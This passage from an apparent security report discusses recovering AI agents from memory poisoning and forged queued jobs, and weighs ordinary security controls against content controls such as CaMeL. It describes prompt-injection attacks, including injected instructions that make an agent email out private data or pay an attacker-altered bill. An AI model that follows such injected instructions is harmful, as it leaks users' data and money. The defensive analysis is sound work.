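| 4. Check stored state | A clean agent would still act on a poisoned note | Experimental: agents cleaned their own memory without losing good entries in 56.1 percent of Chen and colleagues' poisoned cases |
| 5. Resume queued work | A worker would still carry out a forged job | Reasoning from how queues work |

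The evidence supports the individual steps but does not compare different orders for carrying them out. In an emergency, a company may have to revoke a credential before it can isolate every machine that holds it, then replace the credential again later. Investigators should copy the logs before the rebuild, which could destroy them.

Checking stored state includes finding what the false data has already affected. A record like Agent-BOM could help trace a poisoned note to the reports, messages and other notes that relied on it.

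Rebuilding a worker leaves the jobs in its queue unchanged, so the shop should compare each job with the original customer request and the orders database before releasing it. The shop should discard any jobs signed with a stolen key and issue new ones from verified requests. It must also look for half-finished work. A worker may have paid a refund just before the shutdown without recording the payment, and running the job again would pay the customer twice.

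### Whether ordinary security is enough

The six agencies argue that organisations should manage AI security within their existing cyber security programmes, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. A stronger view is that ordinary controls are enough if applied well.

The intrusions at Hugging Face and Salesloft are the best evidence that ordinary controls matter, because neither attacker had to deceive the victim's model. They can also limit attacks that do deceive a model, as a network allowlist did in Lan and colleagues' test.

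Newer models also weaken the case for special controls. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would have reduced the number of tasks it completed on that benchmark without preventing any successful attacks. But the researchers warn that the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model, and they point to a large public competition in which at least some attacks succeeded against each leading model tested.

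The opposing view is that agents also need controls on how the content they read leads to actions. Its best evidence is that attacks can succeed using only the agent's legitimate tools, as 39.1 percent did in Ji and colleagues' test. A separate identity and a fresh credential would not stop these attacks, because the agent is authorized to make the tool calls. In Tallam and Miller's example, a sandbox permits email, so it does not stop an injected instruction from making the agent email out private data.

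The agencies' advice supports part of this view. They recommend that agents consider how trustworthy their data sources are and that people approve high-impact actions.

Ordinary controls deserve priority because the content controls depend on them. An intruder who takes over the host could rewrite SEAgent's labels or replace CaMeL's interpreter. Once ordinary controls are in place, content controls are most worthwhile where an agent reads outside text and can also take expensive or irreversible actions. An agent that only summarises public web pages gains much less from them.

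Some cases defeat both approaches. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently designed defences struggled with much the same few cases. In one, a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a document, but an attacker has changed the bill. The agent has permission to pay, and the user has told it to rely on the document. A rule against using untrusted data would also block payment of genuine bills, so the company has to compare the bill with something the attacker cannot edit, such as its own purchase order.
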